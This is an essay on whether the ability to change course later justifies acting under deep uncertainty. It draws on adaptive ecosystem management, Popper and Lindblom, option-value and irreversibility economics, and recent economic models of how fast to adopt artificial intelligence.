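# Acting Now and Correcting Later: When Correctability Justifies Action under Deep Uncertainty

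## The argument and its premises

People often defend actions whose effects nobody can foresee by appealing to correctability. They admit that they do not know whether the action will do good or harm, but propose to take it, watch what happens, and change course if the results are bad. This defence has a long history in political philosophy and public administration, and since the 1970s ecologists have tried to turn it into a working procedure for managing fisheries, forests and wetlands.

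A cook who does not know how much salt a soup needs adds a pinch, tastes, and adds another if needed. This works because the cook can taste the result within seconds, the same person tastes and adds the salt, and adding too little does no harm. The method's weakness is that salt is easier to add than to remove.

Governments use the same method on a larger scale. Farming had taken over much of the Everglades, a vast marsh in Florida, and dikes and canals upstream had altered the flow of water through the rest. The number of wading birds fell drastically. Walters and Holling (1990) report in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* that a quota set in the 1970s to deliver more water to the national park did not reverse the decline. In 1983 Congress authorised two years of tests of other delivery plans, which it later extended. Under the Rainfall Plan of 1985, managers would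 release water to restore, as far as possible, the natural variation between seasons and between years. Its backers hoped that it would be the first round of repeated testing.

### Four terms

Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes that matter, or even what all those outcomes are. A city deciding whether to enlarge its reservoirs for a changing climate faces deep uncertainty because the uncertainties in regional climate forecasts are large and hard to quantify, whereas a roulette player faces ordinary uncertainty, knowing every possible result and its odds. Both examples come from Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018), which defines the term more broadly to include doubt about how to value the outcomes and about which actions are available now or will be later. Under that definition, whether anyone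 will be able to correct a mistake may also be deeply uncertain.

Correctability is the expected share of the remaining harm that later correction would prevent, given that the action turns out to be bad. Suppose a town closes a street to cars, and the closure, if it is a mistake, would cost the shops £1 million over ten years. If the town could be expected to reopen the street soon enough to save them £900,000 of that, the correctability of the closure is 0.9. This figure does not depend on how likely the closure is to be a mistake.

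Lag is the time from the action to an effective correction. It includes the time it takes for the harm to become visible, for someone to decide on a change, and for the change to work. In the Everglades, a consensus on the causes of the birds' decline had emerged only by the early 1980s, the new plan came in 1985, and ecological responses on that scale can take several decades.

An effect is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost so much or take so long as to defeat the purpose. The extinction of a species is a clear example. The drained land at the edge of the Everglades is a harder case, because the marsh could perhaps be restored, but only by removing the farms and suburbs.

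### The five steps

Written out, the defence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Acting now offers a gain that waiting would lose.
2. If the action is harmful, someone will notice the harm in time.
3. Those in charge will then be able and willing to change course.
4. The change will stop or undo most of the harm.
5. So not knowing whether the action is good is no sufficient reason against taking it.

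People who offer the defence rarely state premise 1, but they need it. If nothing is lost by waiting, a careful person studies the action first. The ecologist C. S. Holling, who did more than most to make trial and error respectable in environmental policy, thought that something is often lost by waiting. In *Notes Towards a Science of Ecological Management* (1974), he calls trial and error an increasingly dangerous way of coping with ignorance, but denies that the answer is to withhold action until we know enough.

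Holling makes premise 2 explicit in the same paper. He writes that ecosystem managers had always presumed that the consequences of a small step would show quickly, so that they could then take a better one. Relying on this presumption, they had enormously increased the output of food and fibre while knowing very little about the systems they managed. The presumption held as long as the errors were minor and other trials remained possible.

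Noticing the harm in time is also harder than it sounds, because someone has to trace the harm to its cause. The Rainfall Plan rested on a single hypothesis, that the animals need a natural pattern of water. Walters and Holling offer two rival hypotheses. At least one species, the white ibis, may have moved its nesting north to the Carolinas. Or the birds may have depended on shallow marshes around the margin of the system, most of which lie outside the area that the plan affects. If either is right, the birds will not recover, and monitoring inside the experimental area will not show why or what to change.

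In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, Holling, Bazykin and colleagues (1978) list minimum conditions for trial and error to succeed, which bear on premises 3 and 4. The trial must leave someone alive to learn from it and must not change the environment irreversibly, and the experimenter must be able and willing to start again. They thought these conditions were becoming harder to meet, partly because trials had grown so large and partly because, once people have sunk enough capital and prestige into a plan, its errors become irreversible in practice even where they are reversible in principle. "We do not like to admit and pay for our past mistakes", they write, so people prefer to patch the plan, and each patch brings more investment and leaves fewer ways out. "Correction" can therefore mean either retreating from a mistake or spending more to prop it up, and only retreat,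 or a patch that works, supports premise 4.

Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020), a blog post on American defence procurement, gives an example of this unwillingness. Once a weapons programme passes an approval stage called Milestone B, the post argues, officials are supposed to have no uncertainties left, and leaders who reopen a question look incompetent. The author doubts that the Pentagon would have gone ahead with the F-35 fighter if it had known in 2001 how the aircraft would turn out, yet the programme survives. One blogger's judgement is weak evidence, but the mechanism matches the one that Holling and colleagues describe, and it can operate even when the harm is visible.

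### A weak version and a strong one

This argument has a weak version and a strong version. The weak version is that, of two actions otherwise alike, the one that people can correct is better. The strong version is that correctability makes up for not knowing whether the action is good.

The weak version is hard to reject outright. A decision-maker who can change course can also decline to, so having the option does no harm to someone who uses it sensibly. In practice, monitoring costs money, and a botched correction can leave matters worse than the original error did, as with the patches just described. These problems reduce the value of correctability, in a bad case perhaps to nothing, but they do not refute the principle.

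The conclusion in step 5 needs the strong version, and an example shows how much the two versions differ. Suppose an action brings a gain of 10 if it is good and a harm of 100 if it is bad. With no prospect of correction, it is worth taking on average only if the probability that it is bad is below one in eleven. With a correctability of 0.9, the expected harm in the bad case falls to 10, and the action is worth taking if that probability is below one half. Correctability raises the threshold substantially, but a person still has to judge which side of it the action falls on. Someone confident that the action is more likely to be good than bad can now justify taking it, but correctability doesn't provide that justification to someone too uncertain to make even that judgment.

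A defender of the strong version could fairly reply that as correctability approaches 1, the remaining harm approaches zero. The probability then hardly matters, because the action may help and can do almost no damage. This seems right for the closed street, and for the soup as long as the pinches are small. Many ordinary decisions also pass this test.

The argument runs into difficulty when nobody can put an upper limit on the harm, because a tenth of an unknown quantity is still unknown. The correctability figure of 0.9 is also an estimate. Whoever makes it has to predict what will show up, who will be in charge and what they will be able to do about it, and Helgeson's list of things that may be deeply uncertain includes the availability of future actions. Someone who cannot judge the action may be no better able to judge the correction. Some decision rules do without probabilities, such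 as choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, but such a rule does not favour acting merely because correction is possible. The dispute over "try it and see" is therefore about the strong version, and mostly about how close correctability comes to 1.

### What the originators asked for

The writers behind the idea all attached conditions to its strong version, but people tend to leave these out when they turn the idea into a slogan.

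The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) developed "piecemeal social engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and related writings, as an alternative to remaking a whole society from a blueprint. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, piecemeal reformers change one institution at a time, aim at a concrete evil such as unemployment, and keep readjusting the institution in light of its effects. Popper favoured small reforms partly because their effects are easier to trace. In a passage that Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes, the piecemeal engineer compares "the results expected with the results achieved" and refuses reforms too complex for anyone to disentangle causes from effects. To make that comparison, reformers must state what they expect before the reform begins, and write it down or at least remember it. Popper also wanted rulers whom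 voters can remove without bloodshed, and a public free to criticise, since planners who silence criticism lose the feedback they need. He therefore treated premises 2 and 3 as matters of constitutional design, which good intentions alone would not secure.

Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, objects that Popper offers a false choice between tackling problems one at a time and rebuilding all of society. Many problems are linked, so that fixing one makes another better or worse, and a reformer may do best to consider them together. Alexander compares policy to a mountain range in which a climber who only steps uphill gets stuck on a minor peak. I think the objection is sound as far as it goes, but it raises a problem for anyone relying on correction, because Popper thought nobody could trace the effects of reforming several linked institutions at once.

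The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar case to administrators. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official in charge of policy on inflation. The official could try to rank every social value and compare every possible policy, including abolishing prices, or could simply try to keep prices level, perhaps with a few other goals. Lindblom preferred the second approach, which makes policy through a series of small changes. The central passage, which Acquisition Talk reprints, gives four ways this avoids serious lasting mistakes. The official knows from past steps what similar steps are likely to do, and does not need to make big jumps that require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. The official can also use each step to test the forecasts behind the previous one, and can often fix an error fairly quickly.

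The word "similar" matters there because muddling through relies on a record of similar past changes. Elsewhere in the essay, in a part that a blog published as *Succession of Comparisons (5b)* (2012), Lindblom explains that an official choosing between slightly different procedures for juvenile courts needs no general theory of delinquency, because a long run of past changes shows what such differences do. An action without precedent has no such record, so it lacks the first of the four protections. In the closing section, which the same blog published as *Successive Comparison as a System* (2012), Lindblom also concedes that the method has no built-in safeguard for all relevant values and may pass over excellent policies simply because earlier steps do not lead to them. Part of the remedy was to staff agencies with people of differing values and backgrounds, so that some parts could act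 as watchdogs over others.

Holling and Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, developed the most demanding form of the idea, adaptive management, which treats each measure as a test of stated hypotheses and revises it by a planned procedure. Rist, Campbell and Frost, in *Adaptive Management*, note that many writers now use the term for little more than "learning by doing". Its founders meant something stricter, and most programmes that took the name fell short of it. Holling and colleagues wanted policies designed in advance so that trial and error could work, and they warned that a series of small steps with no apparent sign of danger can end with one that tips a system into a wholly different state. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, rejects acting as though there were no uncertainty in the hope that mistakes will reveal themselves. He asks instead for mathematical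 models that generate rival hypotheses, a statistical analysis of how uncertainty will develop under each policy, and a deliberate search for the actions from which managers would learn most.

The ecologists Walters and Holling still use probabilities. In one example, they compare keeping a fish stock at its present size with an experiment to increase it. Keeping the present size is worth 1.0 whichever size is best. The experiment is worth 0.5 if the present size is best and 2.0 if a larger one would be better. On average, the experiment is worth more if the probability that the present size is best is below two thirds. This comparison requires an estimate of that probability, and the 2.0 already includes the benefit of learning and switching to a better policy.

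Their calculations also conflict somewhat with the advice to take small steps. Popper and Lindblom liked small steps because small mistakes are easy to repair. In the harvest problems that Walters and Holling review, the best choice in any year was either to ignore the uncertainty or to disturb the system fairly dramatically, since minor experiments involved some loss and taught very little. A small trial is safer under premise 4, but its effects may be too slight to notice, in which case premise 2 fails.

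## What the possibility of changing course is worth

The weak version of the argument leaves open how much the ability to correct an action is worth. Economists measure this as option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. They have worked on the theory since the 1970s, first for decisions about wild land and later for factories and pollution. They can use it to calculate the value of being able to change course, and to work out when it is better not to start.

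### One decision made three ways

Suppose an action has effects that last for two periods, say two decades. It is equally likely to be good, bringing a gain of 20 in each period, or bad, bringing a loss of 15 in each. Doing nothing brings zero. A gain in the second period counts as much as a gain in the first. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the action is good or bad, even if nobody has taken it.

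| Choice | If good | If bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 20 + 20 = 40 | −15 − 15 = −30 | 5 |
| Wait, then act only if the news is good | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 10 |
| Act now, and stop if the news is bad | 20 + 20 = 40 | −15 + 0 = −15 | 12.5 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as the irreversible action, but an analyst who checked only whether the action's average value was positive would approve it, because that value is 5. Someone who waits gives up the first period's average gain of 2.5 but has an even chance of avoiding a second-period loss of 15, which is worth 7.5. Someone who acts now and can stop keeps the 2.5 and also gets the 7.5.

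The ability to stop is therefore worth 7.5, the difference between 12.5 and 5. If the action is irreversible, that 7.5 is the reason to wait. Anyone who defends an action by saying "we can always change course" is relying on a theory that also implies we should delay when we can't change course.

Even the fully reversible action does harm in the bad case. "Reversible" here means that people can end the action without further loss, but they can't recover what they lost in the first period. The action would lose 30 over two periods, and stopping after the first saves 15 of that, so its correctability is only 0.5.

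The ranking also depends on the odds. The irreversible action pays on average whenever the chance that it is good exceeds three in seven, or about 43%, but it beats waiting only when that chance exceeds 60%. Between those two figures, an ordinary calculation of average costs and benefits approves a project that ought to wait. The reversible action beats waiting as soon as the chance passes 43%, which is also the point at which its first period alone pays on average. This agrees with a result in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, a paper on business investment: when a firm can fully reverse an investment, uncertainty does not affect the timing, and the firm need only compare current revenue with the current cost of capital. Being able to stop thus spares a person from judging the distant future, but they still have to judge whether the next period is likely to go well. (The case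 for acting is stronger if the news comes only to those who act.)

### From a ring road to a financial option

Two papers published in 1974 brought this reasoning into environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed the complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as though it were certain. They showed that in some important cases uncertainty about environmental costs reduces the net benefit of an activity, so an efficient policy restricts it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

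Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version of the model that explains why averages mislead. A planner can develop a tract of wild land in the first period or the second, and development is permanent. A planner who expects to learn nothing works out the average result of developing and the average result of preserving, and takes the greater. A planner who expects to learn the truth will pick the better choice in each possible case, so the right procedure is to find the greater result in each case first and average afterwards. The second figure can never be lower than the first. If X is the second-period result of acting, and doing nothing brings zero, then

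E[max(X, 0)] ≥ max(E[X], 0),

where E stands for the average over the possible cases. In the two-decade example the left side is 10 and the right side 2.5. The gap of 7.5 is the option value, and a planner who has already developed the land gets none of it.

Fisher and Hanemann apply the model to a wild relative of corn that botanists found in a remote mountain region of Mexico. It grows back every year without replanting, and breeders might cross it with ordinary corn. Some of the figures are hypothetical. Preserving the land has a 25% chance of bringing any benefit, and at best would bring $6.82 billion; developing it has a 90% chance of some benefit, and at best would bring $7 billion. On average, future development is worth $3.111 billion and future preservation $0.763 billion. But a planner who waits can still develop later, so the gap between those averages doesn't affect the decision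 about timing. Developing immediately is justified only if its current benefit exceeds that of preserving by more than the option value of $328 million.

Option value counts against the irreversible choice, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call it a "shadow tax". The economist A.M. Freeman had argued that it could be negative. They reply that he had confused it with the overall advantage of preserving the land, which can be negative. Option value itself can't be, but a good enough project can still be worth starting at once. They quote Arrow and Fisher, who likewise say that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action and that the planner then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs as usual. They also agree with Freeman that nobody should measure option value separately and add it as another benefit, because an analysis that properly allows for learning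 already includes it.

Economists who study business investment arrived at a similar rule. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information it could expect to gain by waiting is worth. In the two-decade example, deferring loses 2.5 and the information is worth 7.5. Robert Pindyck argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that with most investments, a firm cannot get its money back but can delay spending it. Such a firm is like the holder of a financial option, who has the right but no obligation to buy at a set price. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed the comparison in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, and the approach is now called real options.

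### Why one calculation gives 7.5 and another gives 5

The term "option value" has different meanings in the environmental and business literatures. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examined how the two concepts are related. According to Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, Fisher tried to show that they were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate found in 2005 that they are not. Traeger then distinguishes them exactly.

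Quasi-option value, the measure environmental economists use, is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. In the example, waiting is worth 10 with the prospect of news but only 2.5 without it, since the person would still go ahead in the second period and collect the average gain. The quasi-option value is the difference, 7.5.

Traeger adds a "simple option value", the value of being able to act later even if no news comes. Here it is 2.5, because the alternative is never to act at all. A person should take an irreversible action now only if its average value exceeds the two option values combined. Here the average value is 5 and the option values total 10, so the person should wait.

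The Dixit-Pindyck value measures how much better off a person is for being able to postpone. Here it is 5, the difference between the 10 a person can get by waiting and the 5 they can get by acting if the offer is now or never. If the value is above zero, the person should postpone.

Confusing the Dixit-Pindyck value with the quasi-option value can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the chance that the action is good rises from 50% to 70%. The irreversible action is now worth 19 on average and waiting only 14, so the person should act at once. The Dixit-Pindyck value is now zero, but the quasi-option value is still 4.5, because waiting would still bring useful information. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann drew a related distinction between option value and the value of information in the decision as a whole. At even odds, the prospect of news is worth only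 5 overall, because a person who expected no news would act at once and get 5 rather than wait and get 2.5.

Neither measure gives the value of being able to stop something already under way. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, offer a more general formula that does. Each choice has its own value of information, which is what later news is worth to someone who has made that choice. An ordinary calculation omits these values, and the correction needed to compare two choices is the difference between their values of information. News is worth nothing to someone who has acted irreversibly, and 7.5 to someone who has either waited or acted and can still stop. The correction between waiting and reversible action is therefore zero, which is why the choice between them depends only on the first period's prospects.

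Fisher and Hanemann developed the formula for a case in which doing nothing is the irreversible choice. An authority can treat the sewage that flows into a lake or leave it untreated. It can stop treatment if it later learns that the lake was in no danger, but if it leaves the sewage untreated and the fish die out, later treatment may not bring them back. Option value therefore favours treating the sewage now. Anyone who wants to use option value has to work out which choice leaves more options open, because it does not inherently favour delay.

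### When the choice is one of degree

The prospect of learning more strengthens the case for keeping options open, a pattern economists call the irreversibility effect. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) tests how general this effect is by comparing two people who are equally uncertain today, one of whom will receive better information before the next decision. Information counts as better only if it would leave people at least as well off as the alternative would, whatever their aims.

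When a choice is all-or-nothing, better information can help only a person who has kept the choice open, so it raises the value of waiting without changing the value of the irreversible action. Anyone who would have waited for poor information will therefore also wait for good information.

Most real choices are about how much to do, and Epstein found a condition that applies to them. Let J(x, b) be the best average result still open to someone who has chosen the amount x and later holds beliefs b. The slope of J in x is the value of a little more x. If this slope is a convex (upward-curving) function of the beliefs, the best x to choose now is higher when better information is expected later. If the slope is concave, the best x is lower, and if it is neither, the best x can rise or fall. This is because better information pushes people's later beliefs towards the extremes, and the average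 of an upward-curving function rises as its inputs spread out.

One of Epstein's examples is a planner who decides how much farmland to pave for highways and cannot unpave it. If later news favours highways, the planner will pave more land anyway, so keeping an extra acre of farmland now has no future value. As the news becomes more favourable to farms, the value of that acre stays at zero and then rises. This makes the value convex, so a planner who expects more informative news should pave less now, and the irreversibility effect holds. Only news that could change the second decision matters. If two reports would both lead the planner to pave more, it makes no difference whether the planner can tell them apart.

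The effect fails in another example. A person divides wealth between spending and saving, and will learn more about the return on savings before deciding again in the second period. Spending is irreversible, so saving is the choice that keeps options open. The prospect of information is a reason to save more, to have money to invest if the return proves high. But it also makes the person better off in future, which gives them less reason to limit spending today. With the standard utility functions that Epstein uses, the second motive is stronger whenever relative risk aversion, a measure of dislike for risk, is above one. In that case, the prospect of better information leads the person to spend more now.

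Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found much the same conflict for substances that may prove toxic and that build up over time. In their model, expected scientific progress justifies lower consumption today only if a person's prudence, the strength of their urge to save against future risks, exceeds twice their aversion to risk. For the standard utility functions, this means relative risk aversion below one. They note that published estimates range from 0.1 to 100. In one simulation that meets the condition, the prospect of better information cuts present consumption from 10 to 4 when the build-up is reversible, and to less than 2 when it is not. With relative risk aversion of 2, the prospect of better information and the irreversibility of the build-up shift present consumption in opposite directions.

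The exceptions may be rarer than this suggests. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the conditions of Gollier and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold even where the conditions fail. They also reinterpret a case that Epstein had left ambiguous, in which a firm buys machinery now and hires workers after learning more about prices. If workers can easily replace machines, a small stock of machinery leaves the firm more room to adjust, and if they can't, a large stock does. They show that in both cases better information moves the firm towards the more flexible stock. The savings case remains an exception, which they trace to people's reluctance to shift spending between periods rather than a dislike of risk.

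Their defence saves the effect by defining flexibility as the range of output the firm could produce. This makes it hard to use as a rule of thumb, because nobody can tell which stock is the flexible one without knowing how the factory works. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a general test, which is that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. That is easy to check for a farmer's field, but checking it may be most of the difficulty in analysing a national economy.

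### When precaution is the sunk cost

Climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to emit less until the damage is clearer. But a country that replaces its coal-fired power stations cannot get the money back if the damage turns out to be small, which is a reason to postpone the replacement. Kolstad (1996) analyses the tension between these two reasons in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD also notes that both benefits and policy costs may be irreversible, and gives fishing fleets as an example of investment with only one use.

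Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, similarly questioned many economists' assumption that the irreversibility effect called for larger emissions cuts now if better information was coming. They showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot settle the question. In a longer working paper with the same title, they also added learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model. For most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information called for smaller cuts now.

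The two results have different causes. Saphores and Carr point out in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect* that Ulph and Ulph left sunk investment out of their model, so wasted power stations cannot explain their finding. Gollier and colleagues partly explain it. In models of this kind, irreversibility means only that emissions cannot fall below zero. They thought a later generation was unlikely to want to cut emissions that far, so the limit gives little reason for caution now.

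Saphores and Carr include both kinds of irreversibility and let the stock of pollution vary at random. When that uncertainty is small, they find no simple irreversibility effect, because the two kinds work against each other. When it is large enough, they find that the planner should cut emissions immediately. Pindyck had found that greater uncertainty about the value society would place on the damage was a reason to delay. Whether uncertainty favors acting or waiting therefore depends on what people are uncertain about and how uncertain they are.

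The strong version of the argument still fails, but these points weaken the common reply that caution always means holding back. Someone who proposes a costly precaution also has to ask whether anyone could undo it.

### What the sums take for granted

All of these models assume known probabilities. If the probabilities are unknown, the right to stop still does no harm, but the choice between reversible action and waiting depends on whether the chance of a good result is above 43%, which may be impossible to know under deep uncertainty.

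The size of the possible loss matters as much. Suppose the bad case loses 100 per period instead of 15. The right to stop is now worth 50 instead of 7.5. But acting now with that right loses 30 on average, while waiting still gains 10. A larger possible loss makes the ability to change course more valuable but acting now less attractive, so a high option value is not a reason to act now.

The models also assume that news arrives in time for the next decision. In Epstein's model it arrives automatically as time passes, and in Traeger's the decision-maker learns the whole truth between the two periods. If the news came only after the second period, the right to stop would be worth nothing, and the reversible action would be worth 5, the same as the irreversible one. Waiting would be worth only 2.5. Late news therefore removes both the benefit of correctability and the reason to wait, because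 a person who waits learns nothing they can use.

Finally, these models assume that the decision-maker acts on what they learn. Epstein's decision-maker revises every belief by the rules of probability and then chooses whatever is best on average, but a ministry or a company may not. If the people in charge carry on despite bad news, the value of the reversible action drops from 12.5 to 5. If they respond to bad news by stopping only half the time, the value is 8.75, which is less than the 10 from waiting, so below some level of correctability it is better not to start. The pressures of sunk capital and prestige that Holling and colleagues described could eliminate the whole 7.5 gained from being able to stop. The 10 from waiting also depends on someone acting on the news, but a person who has waited only has to not start, which is probably easier than closing down something that already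 has staff, customers and defenders.

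## Learning by acting and learning by waiting

In most option-value models, information about an action arrives over time, even if nobody acts. This is learning by waiting, which includes learning from study. Learning by doing requires someone to take the action, and it is faster when they act on a larger scale. The case for acting now is strongest when doing is the only way to learn.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), made that case for technology in general. He objected to "trial without error", the demand that nobody introduce a technology until they have solved the problems it will cause. People discover many of those problems, and their remedies, only by using the technology. A society that forbids such trials avoids their errors but also forgoes knowledge that would have made the society safer. Wildavsky had already used the phrase as the title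 of a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), in which he denied that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor had refuted his earlier thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all.

The argument works only if people can survive the errors and recover from them. Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance, but thinks that learning from errors how to recover is usually the better strategy. That exception matters a lot when nobody knows an action's worst outcome. The argument also depends on the trial being the only way to get the knowledge. If a laboratory study would reveal the same problem, banning the trial loses much less.

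The two-decade example from the previous section illustrates how much it matters whether people have to act to get the news. The action gains 20 per period if it is good and loses 15 if it is bad, and it can be stopped after one period. When everyone got the news, acting beat waiting only if the chance of a good result was above 43%. If only those who act get the news, acting is worth it when that chance is above 27%. Someone who puts the chance at one in three expects to lose 3.3 in the first period but gain 6.7 in the second, because they will continue only if the action has turned out well.

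If nobody can stop the action, the person who takes it can't use what they learn by doing it. Learning by doing still changes the decision, because waiting then provides no information. The irreversible action is therefore worth taking whenever its average value is positive, which requires a probability above 43%, compared with 60% when waiting does provide information.

### Clearing part of a forest

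People can often learn what an irreversible action will do by doing part of it first. In 1984 Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, studied a planner who can find out the effects of clearing wild land only by clearing some of it. They concluded that the planner should clear at least a small portion. Freeman assumed that clearing any amount reveals the full effects, so a tiny patch would be enough.

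Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assume instead that the chance of learning rises with the area cleared. Felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out, and a deeper well is more likely to show whether there is oil. They also allow some information to arrive without any action. Their "testing value" is what a planner gains from being able to learn by acting as well as by waiting.

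Suppose that leaving a forest standing costs 0.3 in lost income in the first period. In the second period, a standing forest is equally likely to be worth 1 more than cleared land or 2 less. Between the periods, the planner has an even chance of learning which is true without doing anything to find out. Keeping the whole forest then gives a one in four chance of learning that it is worth 1 more. The expected gain is 0.25, which is less than the 0.3 lost by waiting, so the planner should clear everything at once.

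Now suppose that clearing also makes news more likely, so that the chance of news rises steadily from 50% if the planner clears nothing to 100% if they clear the whole forest. The best plan is to clear 60% of the forest, which raises the chance of news to 80%, and keep the remaining 40% until the news comes. The testing value is 0.04. Learning by doing saves part of the forest here, because the planner would otherwise have cleared all of it.

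The effect is reversed if keeping the forest costs only 0.1. A planner who can learn only by waiting then keeps all of it, while one who can also learn by doing clears 20%. Learning by doing thus makes both bold and careful planners more moderate. Attanasi and Montesano also find that the testing value rises with the chance of news arriving by itself, because the planner then doesn't have to destroy as much forest to learn.

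### When only adoption teaches

Economists have recently applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, partly to allow time to develop safety rules. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) asks whether delay would teach anyone about the harms.

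The model has two periods. A planner, who stands for society, chooses how widely to adopt a technology, on a scale x from 0 (nowhere) to 1 (everywhere). Adoption brings a benefit b per unit of scale in each period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, in which case it also does damage d per unit, where d is greater than b. The planner discounts second-period results by a factor δ. If the technology is harmful, a warning arrives before the second period with probability x, so the planner learns more by adopting more widely, from nothing at x = 0 to whether the technology is harmful at x = 1.

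Let b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9. A planner who ignores learning adopts if b > μd, that is, if μ < 0.20.

Suppose first that the planner can reverse the adoption. Adopting everywhere brings b − μd on average in the first period. In the second, the planner continues only if the technology is harmless, which adds δ(1 − μ)b. The total is positive if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9 / 5.9 ≈ 0.32.

Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 0.46, but the payoff gives a plus sign. At μ = 0.30, the planner accepts an average loss of 0.50 from adoption in the first period in order to learn, and adoption gains an average of 0.63 in the second. Partial adoption is never best here, because a smaller trial saves money only by making a warning less likely.

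If adoption is irreversible, the planner can expand in the second period but can't retreat. There are three possible outcomes. If the technology is harmless, the planner goes on to adopt it everywhere. If it is harmful and no warning comes, the planner does the same and loses d − b. If it is harmful and a warning comes, the planner stops expanding but is stuck with the scale already reached. The average value of starting at scale x is therefore

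x(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μ)b − μ(1 − x)(d − b) − μx²(d − b)].

The last term contains x² because a larger start makes a warning more likely and also leaves more damage that nobody can undo. The expression is greatest at

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)),

or at full adoption if this comes to more than 1. Full adoption is right only if μ is below b / (d + δ(d − b)), or about 0.12. At μ = 0.15 the best scale is 0.73, and at μ = 0.20 it is 0.50.

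At μ = 0.20 the planner breaks even on average in the first period. In the second, the planner has an 80% chance of gaining 1, a 10% chance of losing 4 because no warning came, and a 10% chance of losing 2 because the warning came but half the economy is stuck. After discounting, the plan is worth 0.18. Full adoption that the planner could reverse would be worth 0.72.

The planner should not adopt at all when μ is above about 0.23. At that point the best scale drops from about 0.41 directly to zero, because a smaller start would be too unlikely to give a warning. The draft's limit of 0.27 can't be right, because at μ = 0.25 even the best positive scale loses 0.11 on average, while not adopting loses nothing.

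In the published version, Gans (2025) concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly when adoption is reversible. *Economic Policy*'s own summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head". With these numbers, that description fits reversible adoption, where the limit rises from 0.20 to 0.32. It fits irreversible adoption much less well, because learning by doing then makes the planner more cautious when μ is between 0.12 and 0.20, and bolder only when μ is between 0.20 and 0.23.

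Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which a study may expose the harm without anyone adopting the technology. The table gives the best first-period scale in each case, assuming the study has a 50% chance of exposing the harm if it exists.

| Chance of harm (μ) | Planner ignores learning | Only adoption teaches, reversible | Only adoption teaches, irreversible | Only study teaches, irreversible |
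|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.20 | any | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At μ = 0.15, a planner who can learn only by adopting should start with nearly three quarters of the economy, while one who faces the same benefits, damage and chance of harm but can learn from a study should wait. At μ = 0.20, waiting for the study is worth 0.36, twice as much as adopting at half scale. Both give the same chance of a warning, so the difference comes from the damage that the adopter can't undo.

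Which of the two cases applies depends on the technology. Gans thinks that testing in advance works where a product behaves in use much as it does in the laboratory, and gives drugs and building codes as examples. It works less well where harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have broader effects on behaviour once everyone uses it. That is plausible, but such harms may also be slow to appear and hard to reverse, and the model assumes that any warning comes before the second period begins.

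### When time does the teaching

Gans was responding partly to an early version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), which makes the opposite recommendation. In their model, a new technology can spread through many sectors of the economy and brings faster growth than the old one. It may also turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), in which case some of the sectors already using it will be unable to give it up.

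Here society learns only by waiting. In the worked example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

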